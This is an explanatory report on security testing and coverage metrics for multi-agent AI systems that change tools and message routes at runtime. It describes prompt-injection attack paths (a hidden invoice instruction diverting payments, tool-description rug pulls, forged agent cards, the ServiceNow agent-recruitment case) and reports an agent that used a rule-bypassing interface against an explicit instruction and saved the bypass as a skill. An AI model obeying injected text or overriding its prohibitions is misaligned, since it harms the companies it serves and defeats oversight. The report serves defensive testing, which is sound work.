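# Security Threat Coverage for Multi-Agent AI Systems That Change Their Tools and Communication at Runtime

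## What is being tested, and what coverage means

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents work together on a task and exchange information and requests. Security testers examine such systems much as they examine other software. They try attacks from a list of known kinds and report what share of the list they tried. That share is the test's coverage, and someone deciding whether the system can go into use may see it.

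Ordinary software mostly stays the same between testing and use. Some multi-agent systems acquire tools, start new agents and reroute messages while running, so the arrangement a tester examined may no longer exist an hour later. How useful a coverage figure is for such a system depends on what was counted, starting with the system's parts.

### Agents, tools and messages

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, picks an action, gets the result, and repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Most actions go through tools, which are functions or services the agent can call, such as those for reading mail, querying a database or making a payment. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) observes that many failures of a stand-alone language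 model end at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. An agent with a payment tool can make a wrong payment without anyone else acting on its output.

A group of agents is a multi-agent system when each agent has its own address and the output of one can affect another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by the interaction between agents, regardless of the number of models. Four agents can therefore share one language model, and an agent that consults three models internally is still a single agent.

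Often one agent is a coordinator (also called an orchestrator or supervisor), which splits a job into parts, hands them to other agents and collects the results. The agents exchange messages, commonly in everyday language, and many systems add a shared memory, where one agent writes entries that others read later. Shared memory is more attractive to an attacker than a message, which goes to its recipient at one moment, because a false entry can influence agents that, as Baek and colleagues note, never had direct contact with the hostile text.

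The system's configuration at any moment consists of which agents exist, which tools each one holds, and who can send messages to whom. A runtime reorganisation is any change to this configuration while the system is running. For example, an overloaded coordinator may start a second copy of an agent, an agent may connect to a tool it did not start with, or a routing rule may bypass an intermediary to save time. Research systems such as DyLAN, which selects the contributing agents as the task unfolds, reorganise by design. Yang and colleagues add that deployed systems may also transfer or withdraw authority and change which participants they trust during a run, while many security evaluations hold all of this fixed.

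### A system that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle the invoices that its suppliers send by mail. The agents have six tools between them, and at the start each tool belongs to exactly one agent.

| Agent | Job | Tools at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | hands out work, reports to staff | send mail |
| Mail reader | opens incoming mail and summarises invoices | read mail, fetch web page |
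| Records agent | looks up suppliers and purchase orders | query records, write shared memory |
| Payments agent | pays approved invoices | pay invoice |

All four agents can read the shared memory. The coordinator exchanges messages with each of the other three, and those three do not message one another.

The attack described here is a prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's own input. In an indirect injection, the kind that concerns the invoice system, the text is in a web page, document or email that the agent fetches. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a separate review of attacks on agents, explains that indirect injection can succeed because a model may treat retrieved content as part of its own prompt when the system does not cleanly separate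 the two.

The attacker is an outsider who controls only the wording of one mailed invoice. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to present it as approved and to give a new bank account for the supplier. The mail reader follows the instruction, so its summary describes an approved invoice payable to the new account. The coordinator receives this summary from an agent inside the system and asks the payments agent to pay the invoice. The payments agent receives a properly formed request from the coordinator, the source of all its requests, and calls the payment tool, which sends the money to the attacker.

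That sequence, from the attacker's point of entry to the harm, is the attack path. No single step looks wrong, because the mail reader is supposed to summarise mail, the coordinator to forward approved invoices, and the payments agent to pay them. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in a published attack, where outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send mail. They conclude that the violation becomes clear only when someone traces origin and authority across the whole run. A tester who examined only the payments agent, using well-formed requests from a coordinator, would find nothing to report.

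### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the evidence comes from penetration tests and red teaming. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time, and ends with a report of the weaknesses the testers found. In red teaming, a team plays an adversary with a goal, such as obtaining a payment, and largely chooses how to pursue it. In AI, people now use the term more loosely, to include automated runs of many prepared attacks.

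Both usually rely on a threat taxonomy, an organised list of the ways a kind of system can be attacked or fail, such as "memory poisoning". Testers use it to decide what to try and to describe what they tried. A checklist is a list of things to do or confirm, such as "restrict who can write to memory". Dehghantanha provides one for agents, in phases that run from hardening the design to monitoring and incident response. A taxonomy with tick boxes is easy to confuse with a checklist, but a tick beside a threat means something different from a tick beside a task.

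A gate is a check outside the model that every call to a given tool must pass before it is executed. Gates are used because nobody can rely on the model to refuse, so Dehghantanha advises treating it as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything runs. A gate on the payment tool might compare the bank account in the request with the one in the supplier records, which would stop the attack above however persuasive the invoice was. It would not check calls to a second payment tool that an agent acquired at runtime if nobody had put that tool behind the gate.

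A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results serve as evidence for particular claims in it, such as that no outsider can cause a payment to an unknown account. Whoever writes the safety case has to explain why the results support the claim, and tends to cite coverage figures in that explanation.

### Coverage as a fraction

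Coverage is the share of a stated list that someone has examined to a stated standard. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, write it down exactly. Let O be the list of things to examine, X the set of tests, and W a rule that decides whether a given test x has examined a given item ω. Then

Cov(X, O, W) = |{ω ∈ O : W(x, ω) holds for some x ∈ X}| / |O|

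Coverage is the number of items on the list that at least one test has examined, divided by the total number of items on the list. If the list is empty, Kahani and Bagherzadeh set coverage to 1 by convention, so a criterion that does not apply to a system scores 100%.

Their own list comes from the structure of the system. The tests must include each agent that a task can reach, each permitted pairing of agent and tool, each forbidden pairing, and each hand-over between agents. Each forbidden pairing must produce a visible refusal or other restriction event. An airline help desk with three agents and two tools has 13 items, made up of three agents, two permitted pairings, four forbidden ones and four hand-overs. The invoice system in its starting configuration has 34 if its designers forbid every pairing not in the table. These are four agents, six permitted pairings, eighteen forbidden ones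 and six hand-overs. If the coordinator then lends the payment tool to the mail reader, a forbidden pairing becomes permitted, and an earlier test that recorded a refusal for it is out of date.

The rule W deserves as much attention as the list. For a forbidden pairing, Kahani and Bagherzadeh require a recorded refusal, a block or an attempted call as evidence. The absence of a call is not enough, because if the mail reader never tried to pay anything during testing, perhaps no test prompted it to. A tester who counted the absence of a call as success could report a much higher figure from the same runs.

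The fraction also doesn't reflect how the tests came out. An attack counts as examined whether it emptied the company's account or failed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that full structural coverage guarantees neither safety nor correct behaviour. In the invoice system, for example, a tester could satisfy all 34 items with honest invoices and a few forbidden requests, without ever hiding an instruction in an email.

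According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no widely accepted standard exists for when a set of agent tests is adequate, and practitioners rely on judgements specific to each project. Different teams can therefore reasonably choose different lists of threats and different rules for counting a threat as covered. A coverage percentage is meaningful only if its author states what it is a percentage of.

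### Four denominators

Reports on AI security use at least four denominators, often without saying which.

The coarsest is a list of threat categories. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, lists ten for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), including goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. Categories this broad overlap, so a tester could file the invoice attack under goal hijacking, tool misuse or cascading failures, and one run might count as covering all three.

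An attack technique is a specific way to carry out a category of attack. Baek and colleagues list five techniques for tool poisoning, including registering a malicious tool and the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then changes. Testing whether a system resists the registration of a malicious tool does not show whether it resists a rug pull.

Research on conventional computer security has measured the gap between these two levels. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques grouped under broad goals called tactics. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) counts how much of the catalogue the detection rules of three commercial products addressed. Splunk's rules covered all 14 tactics and 100 of 191 techniques, so their coverage was 100% or 52% depending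 on whether one counts tactics or techniques. Across the three products, technique coverage ranged from 48% to 55%, and it fell to 25–26% without the low- and medium-risk rules. Between a tenth and an eighth of the techniques had exactly one rule. The rules date from October 2022 and detect attacks on ordinary computers, so the percentages do not carry over to AI agents, but any catalogue with a coarse and a fine level can produce the same kind of gap.

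The fine level, techniques, also changes between catalogue versions, so a technique score needs a version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques in the October 2026 edition of the main ATT&CK catalogue. Splunk's hundred would be 44% of that total, assuming all of them are still on the list. MITRE's separate catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, now has monthly releases, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single phase of work.

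Configurations and attack paths are specific to a particular system, unlike categories and techniques. In the starting configuration of the invoice system, hostile text can enter through an email, a web page, or a supplier record that contains the supplier's wording. It can do damage through three tools, by paying money out, emailing information out, or leaving false entries in the shared memory. That makes nine combinations of entry and harm before anything has changed. Suppose the coordinator then decides that small invoices can go straight from the mail reader to the payments agent. The technique is still a hidden instruction, but the attack path is one step shorter and bypasses any check the designers placed at the coordinator. The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of agents and tools, and a test in one configuration is evidence about the others only if someone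 can explain why the result should carry over.

Unlike the other three, attacker effort has no natural total, so a tester has to declare a budget, such as a number of attempts, an amount of time, or a degree of access to the system, and measure coverage against it. Results also depend on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that the attacker changes the attack in response to the target's behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations use a fixed attack, and that defences typically perform worse once the attacker can query the defended system and refine the attack. One failed attempt with a stock phrase is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who can send a new invoice every morning.

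Suppose a tester writes one test for each of the ten categories on the OWASP list, using one technique in each. Every test delivers its hostile text by mail and checks for an unauthorised payment. Each test runs once, with fixed wording, in the starting configuration. The declared attacker budget is 50 attempts per test.

| Denominator | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threat categories (OWASP) | 10 of 10 | 100% |
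| Attack techniques (the 32 threat families of Baek and colleagues as a stand-in) | about 10 of 32 at best | 31% |
| Combinations of entry and harm, starting configuration only | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Attempts within the attacker budget | 1 of 50 per test | 2% |

The technique figure overstates coverage because many of those families contain several techniques. The third row includes only the system's starting configuration.

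This tester can truthfully report that all listed threats were tested, but readers can't judge what that shows without knowing which list was used, what counted as a test, and how hard the attacker tried. If the system reorganises itself, they also need to know which of its possible configurations the tests reached.

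## Listing what can change while the system runs

A tester has to work out which configurations the system can enter before saying which of them the tests reached. The designers' diagram shows only the starting configuration, so the tester has to describe the range of possible configurations and identify what keeps the system within it.

The usual way to look for weaknesses is threat modelling, in which an analyst draws the parts of a system, marks the trust boundaries (the points where data or authority passes between parties that are not equally trusted) and asks what an attacker could do at each one. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) argues that agents disrupt this method because the language model selects which boundaries to cross during the run. With several agents, the boundaries can also move, for example when an agent from another company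 joins.

### An inventory with limits

The inventory lists agents, tools, credentials, memory and message routes. Credentials are the keys or passwords that a caller presents to a tool, and limits on tool use often depend on them. If the mail reader and the payments agent use the same service account, the payment tool cannot distinguish between them. The tester records who can read memory, who can write to it and how long entries last. The inventory should include every open message route, even those the ordinary workflow never uses.

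The list is long even for a small system. In the code of a single agent with five tools, Leath and Huang's scanner found 24 assets, such as databases and secrets, with 169 data flows between them. Such a scan cannot include tools that the agent acquires later.

The tester then marks each entry as fixed, variable within stated limits, or forbidden, and names whatever enforces the mark. The enforcing mechanism has to be outside the model, for the same reason that a gate does. If nobody can name one, the entry is variable without limit, whatever the design document promises. For the invoice system, the company might settle on these rules:

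| Item | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | the four at the start are fixed; new ones forbidden | the program that runs the agents cannot start others |
| Pay invoice, send mail, write shared memory | fixed: each stays with its first holder | each tool accepts only that agent's credential |
| Read mail, query records, fetch web page | variable: any of the four agents may hold them | a gateway refuses other callers; a network filter limits web requests to known suppliers' sites |
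| Credentials | fixed: one per agent; lending forbidden | the gateway attaches them, so the agents never see them |
| Shared memory | fixed: all four read, the records agent writes | database permissions |
| Message routes | the six through the coordinator are fixed; the other six forbidden | the message service's access list |

Under these rules, the coordinator can lend the record query to the payments agent, which can then look up a bank account itself. The coordinator cannot open a new route or move the three tools that do damage. The arrangements these rules allow are the system's permitted configurations.

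### How the set of tools changes

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services. The client, the program running the agent, asks a server for a list of its tools. It then passes their names and descriptions to the model, which chooses what to call. The MCP page on tools allows the list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse calls.

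According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and no longer allows a server to offer a different tool list to each connection. The list can still depend on the credential sent with the request. One server might offer two tools to the mail reader and five to the payments agent, so the tester's inventory needs a separate, dated list for each combination of server and credential.

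Clients can also work from an old list. Each list carries a suggested lifetime during which the client may reuse it, and a server announces changes only to clients that have subscribed. An announcement can also fail to arrive. The Model Context Protocol developer documentation describes a software kit whose built-in mechanism for sending announcements works within one process, so a company that runs its server as several processes has to connect those processes itself.

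Clients have also differed in how they respond. In *MCP*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's user forum, users discuss the editor's failure to act on changes during a session, which leaves an agent with the tool list it started with. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, made another editor, Zed, reload changed tools automatically, so an agent can gain a tool without a restart. The inventory should therefore record the client and its version.

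Names are a poor way to identify tools, because MCP calls for unique names only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called "pay_invoice", and the servers themselves may even have the same name. In its release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without reading the rest of the message. A gateway that checked only the name would also approve an impostor tool with the same name on a server the agent found later, so the rule should also specify the server's address.

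### Descriptions that change after approval

A tool can also change while keeping its name and its place on the list. The model reads the tool's description as part of its input, so new wording can steer an agent much as a new instruction would. DZone, a site for software developers, recounts a June 2026 Microsoft write-up of this form of rug pull, in which the description changes after a company has reviewed and approved the tool. The attack succeeds even though every call looks normal.

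Suppose the supplier records belong to an outside vendor, and an attacker takes over the vendor's server. The attacker rewrites the query tool's description so that agents treat a certain bank account as verified. The system still has the same four agents, six tools and message routes, so a tester comparing configurations would find no difference. MCP's listed fields for a tool include no version number or fingerprint that would reveal the edit.

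A client or gateway can add the fingerprint itself. In Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, the gateway hashes each tool's description and the formal definition of its inputs, producing a short code that changes if the text does. It then compares current tools with a stored baseline.

The check also raises alarms about harmless edits. The practitioner's account *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* (trackr.live) attributes these false alarms to ordinary updates. When a maintainer rewords three descriptions in a new version, the hashes change just as they would in an attack. It suggests sending such changes to a re-approval queue, which helps only if somebody reads the new wording. A hash of the description also does not cover the tool's code, which the server's owner can change without touching the description.

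### How agents find and create other agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three ways for a client to find a card: at a fixed path on the other agent's web domain, through a registry, or from a configuration written in advance.

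These discovery methods affect the inventory very differently. A configuration written in advance gives the tester a complete list of possible partners, though the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* notes that it makes new or updated agents harder to find. With a registry, the possible partners are whatever the registry contains, and its operator can apply access rules. If an agent may fetch a card from any domain, the tester can't list every possible partner, and an address in a hostile email could lead the coordinator to the attacker's own agent. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, explicitly includes discovery during a task, when the agent finds that it needs something.

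A2A also hides the other agent's tools, memory and model. In the inventory, the tester can list an outside agent, its card and the data the company sends it, but has to mark the agent's tools as unknown.

The card itself may be false. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare describes copies of trusted cards with only the address changed, and cards whose descriptions contain injected instructions. A digital signature lets the client detect changes made after signing, but it does not show that the signer is someone the company should send work to.

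Systems can also start new agents, which may inherit something from the agent that started them. Yang and colleagues count inherited memory and authority among the ways a compromise can outlast its source. If the mail reader has read a hostile invoice and the coordinator starts a copy of that agent with the same history, the copy's input already contains the injected instruction.

Existing agents can also pass on authority. Under A2A, an agent that needs a login or a human approval can pause its task and ask for it. If the task came from another agent, that agent can pass the request further up. Ghumare points out that pausing does not itself authorise anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. The inventory should therefore record who can grant authority, for what purpose and until when. It should also record how to withdraw that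 authority, because Yang and colleagues list revoking authority that has already spread as an open problem.

### A case of agents recruiting agents

In November 2025, news outlets reported an attack that grew because agents found one another at runtime. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, got an apparently harmless agent on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, to recruit more powerful ones. Those agents could change records and email the contents of other records to outside addresses, even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

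The attack relied on default settings rather than a broken access rule. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Can Exploit Default ServiceNow AI Assistants Configurations to Launch Prompt Injection* reports that agents joined the same team automatically and that other agents could discover them by default. Costello, in The Hacker News (2025), called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it clarified its documentation without changing the product.

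This was a demonstration by a company that sells monitoring for such systems, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes it as risk research, not as an incident. It shows that the route exists, but not how often anyone uses it. The route was open from the start, so a tester who listed only the links in the intended workflow would have left it out of the inventory.

### Eight ways a configuration can vary

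An attack's reach depends on more than agents, tools and links. Yang and colleagues describe a multi-agent system along eight dimensions, and the table applies these to the invoice system. The last column includes changes that the company's rules forbid, because a tester needs to check that they are actually impossible.

| Dimension | Invoice system at the start | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
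| Communication topology: who can message whom | all messages go through the coordinator | the mail reader gets a direct route to the payments agent |
| Protocol semantics: the form of messages and the security information they carry | plain-language summaries that name the sender of the invoice | a shorter format drops the sender |
| Composition: which agents take part, in what roles, and how independent they are | four roles, one shared language model | the payments agent switches to another model |
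| Coordination mechanism: how contributions become a decision | the coordinator decides alone | the records agent must also agree to large payments |
| State architecture: where information is stored, who can access it and for how long | lasting shared memory with one writer | a new agent starts with a copy of another's history |
| Membership and trust: who may join and whom the others trust | four known members | a second mail reader joins with full trust |
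| Authority placement: who holds or can pass on privileges | only the payments agent can pay | the coordinator lends out the payment credential |
| Oversight architecture: who can observe what | a log at the coordinator | messages start to bypass the log |

One change can affect several rows. A direct route from the mail reader to the payments agent changes the topology, removes the coordinator from the decision and keeps the message out of the log. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which dimensions vary between the configurations they compare, and to change one at a time where possible. They also caution that more interaction does not always reduce security. Requiring a second agent to approve large payments adds messages but may make theft harder.

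### Counting the configurations

Only some of these differences are easy to count. In a system with four agents and six tools, each agent could message any of the other three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible directed links. Each agent could also hold any of the six tools, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 possible agent-tool pairings. Each of these 36 links and pairings can be present or absent, so there are 2^36 possible configurations, or about 69 billion.

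A fifth agent raises the number of links to 20 and the number of pairings to 30, which makes 2^50 possible arrangements, more than a quadrillion. Most would be useless for paying invoices, and the system may never enter them, but the count includes every arrangement that no rule excludes. It does not include differences in the contents of memory, the wording of tool descriptions or the choice of language model.

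The company's rules fix all 12 links, six on and six off, and the 12 pairings for the three tools that can do damage. The other 12 switches can each be on or off, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 permitted configurations. A program can list them all instantly, and a tester can sample them methodically, for instance by choosing tests that together cover every pair of settings.

The order of changes matters too, because agents and memory retain traces of earlier configurations. Suppose the mail reader borrows the record query tool and looks up a supplier's bank details. When it returns the tool, the configuration is the same as before, but the mail reader's history now contains the bank details, and a hostile invoice could get it to pass them on. A test in the starting configuration with an empty history would not show this.

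If each step flips one of the 12 free switches, there are 12^10 possible sequences of ten changes, or about 62 billion. That is nearly the number of configurations there were without any rules. Many sequences will be equivalent for security purposes, but treating them as equivalent requires a reason. One such reason would be that an agent's history is cleared whenever the agent gives up a tool, if the tester has checked that the clearing works.

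### Rules without enforcement

The figure of 4,096 assumes that none of the 24 fixed switches can change. If the message service accepts any route and only the coordinator's instructions forbid the direct ones, the 12 direct links can also change, and the system can enter 2^24 configurations, almost 17 million. The instructions may make the additional configurations less common, but an attacker can still reach them by getting an agent to ignore its instructions.

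*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an incident of this kind. An open-source program for running agents saved skills the model had written for itself and applied later refinements without review. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and then saved the bypass as a reusable skill. The developers reported this from their own system, not from a controlled experiment, but it shows a written prohibition failing and the result carrying over into later tasks.

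Zabolotnii proposes that no learned component should be able to widen its own authority, and that an action should stop if a mandatory check fails or returns no answer. After switching components or changing the policy, the system would check again whether a component is eligible. A human approval would lapse if the versions it referred to changed before the action. In the invoice system, permission to use a tool would therefore end when the tool's description changed.

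Enforcement can still miss problems its designers did not think to check for. In one of Zabolotnii's tests, on constructed coding cases, strict gates let through 35 of 79 inserted faults. A model from another vendor wrote the cases without seeing the gates, and a gate cannot block a fault that nothing in the system detects. Each mechanism listed in the enforcement column of an inventory therefore needs its own test.

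### What restrictions cost

Runtime changes are often useful, which is a reason not to shrink the count by forbidding them all. The Cursor forum thread gives several reasons for changing the tool list. A server can show a single tool at first and load the rest on request, reveal a user's own tools after login, or offer only the tools that suit the current project. Each keeps unneeded descriptions out of the model's input, which saves money and space. Freezing the list could mean giving every agent every tool from the start, which would be worse for security than letting the list vary.

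Flexibility also adds risk. Leath and Huang find the largest attack surfaces in agents built to be as capable as possible, with broad tool access and lasting memory. Having a person approve each change is a compromise, but it takes up that person's time. Under Zabolotnii's scheme, a review that nobody completes by the deadline leads to a delay or a stop, never to automatic approval. A company that uses this rule needs enough reviewers to keep its invoices from being delayed.

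In the invoice system, a direct route from the mail reader to the payments agent would save a few seconds on small invoices but remove the coordinator's check, so there is a strong case for forbidding it. A second mail reader at the end of the month is more useful, and the company can allow one without allowing every possible kind of fifth agent. If the copy always has the same tools and routes as the original, it adds only one switch, present or absent, doubling the count from 4,096 to 8,192. The copy should also start with an empty history so that it does not inherit an instruction from an invoice the original has read.

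## Choosing threat lists and judging how complete they are

An inventory of configurations shows where an attack could occur. Threat lists describe what an attacker might do there, and several organisations publish them for AI agents. The choice of list matters because it sets the denominator of the coverage figure, so a threat missing from the list can never lower that figure.

### What the main lists count

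The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the source of the ten categories in the earlier coverage example, lists broad risks, meaning outcomes that an organisation wants to avoid, such as agents misusing their tools. OWASP also publishes a threat modelling guide for multi-agent systems. The guide uses the layers of MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The analyst considers what could go wrong at each layer of the technology in turn.

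MITRE's ATLAS, like ATT&CK, groups techniques under tactics. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. One grade, "feasible", means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A filter for these grades, which Cunningham (2026) lists among the recent additions, lets testers separate laboratory results from techniques with stronger evidence.

Microsoft's list consists of failure modes, which describe what goes wrong in the system. Several techniques can lead to the same failure mode. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) summarises two relevant publications from NIST, the US standards agency. One is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The other, the AI Risk Management Framework, sets out what an organisation should do about risk under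 the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

| List | What it counts | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ten broad risks | explaining to non-specialists what the testers looked for |
| OWASP multi-agent guide, with MAESTRO | threats at each layer of the technology | finding parts of the design that nobody has examined |
| MITRE ATLAS | tactics and techniques | writing specific tests |
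| Microsoft's taxonomy, version 2.0 | failure modes | planning a red-team exercise |
| NIST attack taxonomy | classes of attack on machine learning | agreeing on terms |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | four management functions | deciding who is responsible for what |

The number of techniques in ATLAS depends on the version, as it does in ATT&CK. Version 5.0.0, which MITRE released in September 2025, had 66. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for version 5.1.0, released two months later, and reports further additions in version 5.4.0 of February 2026. Inside Job's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) also gives 84, but for version 5.4.0, so the two pages agree only if the February additions included no top-level techniques. A tester who had tried 33 techniques would have covered 50% of the September list but 39% of the November one. Counting the entries in the data file that MITRE distributes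 with each version is safer than copying a total from another page.

Totals also change when maintainers reorganize a list. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment", bringing the main catalogue to 15 tactics. Splunk's rules covered all 14 tactics in the earlier study, but they would cover 14 of 15 if all the defense evasion rules belonged to only one of the two new tactics.

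### Joining lists without counting twice

A single attack can appear in several threat lists because some lists classify risks, while others classify techniques, failure modes or layers. In the invoice attack, the hidden instruction is a technique, and the failure mode is that the mail reader follows it. The theft comes under one or more of OWASP's risks. The attack also crosses several layers because it involves a language model, a message service and a payment tool. All of these descriptions are correct, so a tester who added up the entries from every list would count this one attack at least four times.

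The simplest way to avoid double-counting across overlapping threat lists is to count each test once and label it with the matching entries from every list. The tester can then report coverage of each list separately. If the company wants one combined list, somebody has to choose a base list and compare every entry in the others with it. An entry that means the same as an existing one adds nothing to the total. A narrower entry becomes a sub-entry of the existing one, and only an entry with no counterpart increases the total.

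Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven categories that the company added in version 2.0. The table compares them with the OWASP Top 10.

| Microsoft's new category | What happens | Nearest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | a plugin or tool description from outside carries instructions that change what agents do | supply-chain vulnerabilities (same) |
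| Goal hijacking | instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | goal hijack (same) |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | an agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and the coordinator does not check | privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication (narrower) |
| MCP and plugin abuse | an attacker exploits the protocol, for instance with a hostile server that overrides a trusted one | tool misuse; supply chain (narrower) |
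| Session context contamination | data planted early in a session biases later steps | memory and context poisoning (narrower) |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | text or images on a screen carry instructions that people do not notice | none of its own |
| Capability disclosure | an agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for asking a person's approval | none of its own |

The ten risks and seven categories make 17 entries, or 12 after overlapping entries are merged. Another analyst might count 11 by putting the visual attack under goal hijacking, because it ends with an agent following hidden instructions. Either total is defensible if the report includes a table showing which entries were merged. Merged entries still need separate tests, since an agent that never misuses its own payment tool may obey a hostile server posing as a trusted one.

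Some published mappings connect threats to defences. Nguyen and colleagues mention a report called SAFE-AI, which links ATLAS threats to the security controls in a NIST catalogue. These links help a designer choose a defence, but controls and threats should not be counted in the same denominator when calculating coverage.

Lists that contain the same threats can look more complete than they are. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled a threat matrix in 2020 that later became ATLAS. Microsoft's own list and ATLAS therefore have a common origin. A US Defense Department guide in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison also takes its threats from ATLAS.

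When threat lists draw on the same sources, a standard way of estimating how many threats are missing tends to give too low a number. If two teams compile lists independently, with n₁ and n₂ entries and m in common, a rough estimate of the total number of threats is n₁ × n₂ / m. Lists of 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common suggest 30 threats, of which the teams have found 25. If one team had replaced two of its unmatched entries with two copied from the other list, 12 would match and the estimate would fall to 25, though the real total would be the same. The formula also assumes that all threats are equally easy to think of, which is unlikely.

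### Scoring sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure completeness directly. They listed 193 threat items for multi-agent systems, grouped them into nine categories, and scored 16 security frameworks against each item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific way to reduce the threat. They counted an item as covered if it scored at least 2.

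| Framework | Covered (score 2 or 3) | Direct and specific (score 3 only) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP leads on both measures, but its share drops from about two-thirds to one-seventh when only specific guidance counts. ATLAS moves from fourth place to second among these four. Coverage here means that a document contains advice about a threat, so a team that used OWASP's list can't report 65.3% as the share of threats it has tested for.

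Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to generate the items. They first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. For each component and connection in it, they prompted the model to think like an attacker and explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A reviewer certified by Nvidia in agentic AI then checked whether they were plausible, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The abstract refers to validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional.

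A model can work through every component, which is tedious for people, and may suggest combinations that they would overlook. But Nguyen and colleagues describe the generated items as plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and they were still searching the literature for each threat. One entry gives attack success rates of "11% to 550%", which suggests that the review missed some errors, since a share of attempts cannot exceed 100%.

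The items also vary greatly in size. Each of the 193 is a heading with more specific threats beneath it. The threats under one workflow heading are numbered up to 149, while a heading on automatic scaling has only two. Some of the catalogue is also specific to Nvidia, because one of the ten parts of the technical description it came from covers an Nvidia product family. These threats include attacks on Nvidia's system for managing remote devices and on the memory of its processors. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't test most of them.

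Nguyen and colleagues also write in the abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, yet they report that OWASP covers 65.3% of all the items. These claims cannot both be true, because the overall share is an average of the shares in the nine categories, weighted by the number of items in each, so OWASP must cover 65.3% or more of at least one category.

The scores for individual categories confirm this. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 items about identity and provenance, a total of 41 points. The maximum score per item is 3, so if n items scored 1, the total could be at most n + 3(19 − n) = 57 − 2n. A total of 41 means n is at most 8, so OWASP covers at least 11 of the 19 items by the study's definition.

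The claim in the abstract may refer to the average over all 16 frameworks. According to a chart caption, no category reaches a mean score of 1.6, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as the point where most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. But a mean below 1.6 doesn't support the claim either, because most of a category's scores could still count as coverage. Memory poisoning, for example, has the highest mean, 1.578. It would have this mean if 57.8% of its scores were 2, which counts as coverage, and the rest were 1.

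Comparisons between the frameworks also need some care. Nguyen and colleagues scored the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, before the October update that added 14 techniques for agents, according to Vectra AI, but they cite the later edition of OWASP's Top 10. Several of the other frameworks were never meant to be threat lists. For example, the US Government Accountability Office wrote its 2021 accountability framework to help auditors question federal agencies. A low score for such a document is little evidence of poor quality.

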